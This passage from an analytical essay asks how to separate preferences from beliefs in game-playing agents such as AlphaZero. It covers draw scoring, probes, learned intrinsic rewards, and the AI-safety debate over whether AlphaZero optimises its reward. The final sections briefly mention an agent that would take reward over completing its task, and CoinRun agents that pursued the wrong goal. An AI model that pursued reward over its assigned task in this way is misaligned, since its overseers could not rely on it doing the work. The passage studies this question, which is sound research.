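The fifth step is the easiest to attack. A similar argument would apply to physics, where a "law" that lists every event in history fits all the evidence, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding real laws. Showing that the reasonable explanation is complex isn't enough, because the policy is complex too, and the shortest way to generate the policy might include the reasonable explanation. This is quite plausible for AlphaZero. Its training program and random seed are a far shorter description of its policy than a list of millions of parameters, and the program explicitly defines the reward.

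But an absurd explanation can use the same program. In this explanation, the agent has no preferences and just follows the policy that the training program produces, which takes only a few more instructions to specify. The sign-reversed explanation also remains as simple as before. The reward in the training program may also not be the goal that best describes the trained agent. For example, the CoinRun agents' program rewarded them for getting the coin, but they ran past it.

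Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, rejects the view that nobody can ever know what an agent prefers. He describes an optimistic scenario, in which an algorithm can learn to tell preferences from biases using a few labelled examples, and a pessimistic one, in which the two are so entangled that the labels don't generalise. He also warns that any simple variable extracted from a policy will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases. The rate at which an agent picks drawish moves is one such variable.

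For a game-playing agent, some of the assumptions are easy to accept, such as that a program that beats Stockfish isn't trying to lose. It is harder to tell whether a program gives draws a slightly low value or makes slightly pessimistic forecasts, because both are small changes to the same sum.

### What the program's design adds

Knowing how an agent works can rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must call or fold. Her opponent Bob has been betting as if his hand were even stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he will probably win because he seems confident. Both explanations fit her call, even though they assign her opposite goals and opposite beliefs.

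They then write a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program could tell which Alice was playing, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. In practice, people would also watch what she did when she knew Bob's hand. A chess experimenter can similarly test an agent in endgames it demonstrably understands.

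AlphaZero's code similarly shows that the search favours moves with high values, so the sign-reversed planner is a false account of how AlphaZero works. But the code has no readable variable for "expects to lose this endgame". That information is spread over the parameters, and a researcher has to look for it with probes and altered inputs, as Michaud and colleagues did with their reward network.

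The training record also provides evidence about causes. If several agents differ only in their score setting and consistently play differently, the score setting is responsible. The record doesn't show whether the setting changed the agents' knowledge or their tendencies. It does show which quantity the value estimate was trained to predict, which we need to know to judge whether the estimate is accurate.

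### What a value estimate predicts

A value estimate resembles knowledge because it predicts a number and can prove right or wrong on average. That number depends partly on the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, which depend on the game and on how the agent and its opponent play. It also depends on how much the trainer chooses to make a draw count.

The same value estimate can be accurate under one scoring of draws and mistaken under another. Suppose an agent scores a draw at −⅙ and correctly forecasts a 5 per cent chance of a win, 90 per cent of a draw and 5 per cent of a loss in an endgame. It values the endgame at −0.15. An agent that scores draws at 0 gives the same value if it wrongly forecasts 5, 75 and 20 per cent. Someone who saw only the value couldn't tell whether the forecast behind it was correct.

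The agent's own play also affects whether its estimates come true. Suppose the endgame is a theoretical draw, but an agent trained with a penalty for draws would lose it 20 per cent of the time. When the trainer removes the penalty, the agent still plays the sharp line. By its own forecast it is right to do so, because it expects −0.10 from the sharp line and −0.15 from the endgame. It avoids the endgame because it plays it badly, and it plays it badly because an earlier preference kept it from practising. It does not dislike draws, and its belief about its own results is not false.

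This third explanation is easy to miss if one considers only taste and error. To detect it, an experimenter could have the agent play out the endgame many times and compare its forecast with both the results and the tablebase. If the forecast matches the results but not the tablebase, the agent has correctly predicted its own weakness. By the definition used here, its avoidance is then a difference in knowledge, even though the old score setting caused it.

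### Do beliefs yield to evidence while values don't?

One proposed test assumes that beliefs change when the evidence changes and values don't. Suppose an image classifier outputs "no" for a blurred photograph of a cat. It could be a cat detector that made a mistake or a dog detector that was right. A sharper photograph should change the cat detector's answer but not the dog detector's.

In the chess version, the experimenter could give the agent better information without retraining it by letting the search look up the endgame in a tablebase. The search would then use the value of a certain draw, 0, instead of the network's forecast of −0.15. If the agent now enters the endgame, it avoided it earlier because of the forecast. If it still avoids the endgame, the policy may be giving the move so low a probability that the search hardly tries it, which a longer search should reveal. In either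 case, the test doesn't examine the draw value used in the search, because the experimenter set that too.

The test works less well during training, because AlphaZero's network learns about results and about their worth from the same number. Imagine two networks that both value a rook endgame at −0.5:

- One trained with draws worth −0.5, and the endgame was always drawn. The trainer now raises the value of a draw to 0.
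- The other trained with draws worth 0, and half of its games in the endgame were drawn and half lost. It now learns to hold the draw every time.

In both cases the new target is 0 and the squared error is 0.25. If the two networks had identical parameters, the value term of the loss would adjust them in the same way. Yet people would describe the first change as a new preference and the second as a corrected belief. The changes differ in their effect on other games, because a new draw value raises the target in every drawn game, while better defence in rook endgames raises it only in those endgames.

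The test can therefore misclassify both preferences and beliefs. Retraining can change what an agent favours, which would make its preference look like a belief. A mistaken belief can look like a preference if it resists correction for a long time, either because the agent avoids the positions that would correct it or because its network has become harder to change.

Giving a network separate outputs for a win, a draw and a loss solves part of this problem, because changing the value of a draw then affects only the final sum, while new results change the outputs. If a network outputs a single number, an experimenter could freeze it and train a small probe to predict the result from its internal activity. An accurate probe would show that the network still distinguishes draws from losses, even if it gives both a low value, but not that the agent uses the distinction when it chooses a move.

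### When the reward itself stores knowledge

If a value estimate is knowledge that depends on a reward, a reward can also be built out of knowledge. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) did this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, using two loops of learning. In the inner loop, an agent started with a random policy and learned over a "lifetime" of many episodes, using only an artificial reward produced by a second network. In the outer loop, the researchers adjusted that second network over many lifetimes so that the agents it trained would collect as much of the real reward as possible.

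In one task, the agent moved around a grid containing three objects. At the start of each lifetime, the program drew a real reward between −1 and 1 for object A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. After training, the artificial reward discouraged visits to B, encouraged the agent to try both A and C in the first few episodes, and then sent it back to the better one. In another task, the agent needed a key to open any of three boxes, but the key earned no reward. Agents trained on the real reward never learned to open a box, but agents trained on the artificial reward did.

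For an agent in the inner loop, the penalty for visiting B is part of its reward. For the system as a whole, the penalty stores a fact learned over many earlier lifetimes, that B is never worth having. If the researchers changed the task so that B was worth up to 1, the penalty would be a mistake, but the agent would go on avoiding B because its reward would still include the penalty. The penalty therefore counts as a value when describing the inner loop and as a belief when describing the whole system.

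Agents can adapt to some changes more easily when knowledge is stored in their reward rather than their policy. Zheng and colleagues gave new agents reversed controls, so that the action for left moved them right, or added diagonal moves. The artificial reward still trained these agents successfully, and it also worked with a different learning algorithm. Agents that carried over a learned policy did badly with reversed controls, because the policy had stored how to move, while the reward had stored where it was worth going. When the controls stayed the same, the agents with a learned policy performed well from the start, while the others had to learn how to move.

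Self-play has a weaker version of the same arrangement. AlphaZero has to learn that a queen is worth more than a knight, which is knowledge about which side tends to win. Once the network has learned this, the search favors capturing a queen almost as if the capture itself were rewarded.

### Three ways to draw the line

One response is that the supposed disposition is only knowledge about a quantity that the trainer chose. On this view, an agent learns to predict either points or wins, depending on which it was trained on, and plays the move with the best prediction. This accounts for much of the difference between score settings without assuming that the agent has preferences. It also explains why a network with several outputs can play in several styles.

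But a prediction doesn't choose a move. A programmer could attach a search that picks the move with the *lowest* predicted chance of winning, and the same network, with the same knowledge, would help the agent lose. The policy is also a problem for this view. It could be called knowledge of which moves the search will try, but when several moves are equally good, the search mostly follows the policy, so the policy helps cause the moves it predicts. The Hex agent's tendency to play bridges may have lasted for this reason, and it is hard to call that tendency knowledge of Hex.

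By contrast, one argument from philosophy holds that values are already present in how an agent divides up the possibilities. For example, someone who has given up a religion that forbids eating meat and dairy together might still plan lunch by asking "meat or dairy?", which affects what they eat. Someone else might care about birds and know that coated windows are safer for them, but buy the wrong window because they compare only single and double glazing. According to this argument, a person's categories can reflect a value they have given up or leave out one they hold, and either the categories or the stated values might need revising.

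A network trained only to win may likewise treat a half-point win and a fifty-point win as the same, as the theory of value equivalence allows. If it kept that grouping when retrained on points, it would still be grouping positions by its old objective. But the argument doesn't apply to an artificial agent whose designer derives its categories from its reward, such as a maze-solving robot that represents only the floor plan, because those categories merely reflect the reward. An AlphaZero agent with one unchanging objective seems closer to the robot, though its architecture also shapes its categories. A retrained agent is closer to the person planning lunch, because its categories may have outlived the objective that produced them. Even then, one could describe a missing distinction as ignorance. The window buyer is harder to describe this way, because they have the knowledge and don't use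 it. To find the same pattern in a retrained Go agent, an experimenter would check whether a probe can read the margin from its network even though the margin doesn't affect its moves.

The remaining position is that knowledge and tendency can be separated wherever the design keeps them apart. Leela Chess Zero predicts results and then applies a draw value, so anyone can change either one without changing the other. The crossed test of training and play-time objectives depends on this. The separation is exact in the search formula but doesn't extend to the whole agent, because the predictions still describe games played under the training objective and the policy has no draw value to adjust.

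This last position is the most useful for experiments because it gives "disposition" a definite meaning in at least one part of the program. The objection from categories still applies to the network, which may lack distinctions that a new objective needs, but it isn't a reason to stop separating knowledge from tendency in the search.

### Does AlphaZero pursue its reward?

AI safety researchers have argued over whether AlphaZero pursues its reward. Those who deny it argue that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations may be aimed at something that merely coincided with reward during training, such as winning or capturing pieces. They first made this argument about agents that learn a policy without planning. They extend it to AlphaZero because its search relies on a learned evaluation of positions, and searching over that evaluation doesn't guarantee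 that the whole system aims at reward. They accept that a system would optimise reward if most of its strength came from searching directly over explicit rewards.

Their critics reply that the search corrects the network. With unlimited time, it would follow every line to the end of the game, where the program scores the real result, so errors in the value estimates would no longer matter. On this view, the network stores results that the search would otherwise have to recompute. If capturing a piece loses the game, a long enough search will find the loss and rule out the capture. The critics also point to programs that give up territory when ahead and take risks when behind, as one would expect if they chose moves to win the game, regardless of the points margin.

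The two sides are partly describing different components. The network alone outputs move probabilities without calculating any reward, so a policy playing without search is best described as a set of habits that reward has shaped. An unlimited search would maximize the score it finds at the end of each line. That score is the play-time objective, which the programmer can change after training. If someone swapped the scores for a win and a loss, an unlimited search would play to lose, however long the network had trained to win. The critics' argument from the limit therefore shows that the search maximizes whatever score it receives during play, which normally matches the training reward.

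Real searches are far from that limit in most positions. With about 35 legal moves per position, two moves by each side can be played in roughly 1.5 million ways, and AlphaZero's training searches ran 800 simulations. In the opening and middlegame, nearly all the values in such a search are the network's learned estimates. Close to the end of a game, many lines reach an actual result, so the same program can depend on those results instead.

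The critics add that training eventually corrects the network's errors. It may not do so in positions that the agent avoids. An experiment could test whether anything other than the result of the game still guides AlphaZero. A researcher could collect positions where taking material loses the game, and see how often the agent takes it with no search, a short search and a long one. If the mistakes disappeared with longer search, the network would have kept a preference for material, or a false belief about it, that search could override. AlphaZero's well-known sacrifices suggest that any such tendency is weak.

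One part of the dispute is whether AlphaZero is a reward optimiser, and no chess position could settle it. Those who deny that reward is the target define a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. AlphaZero never faces that choice. Its search represents the board and the rules but not the computer that records the score, so no move could earn it a +1 without winning.
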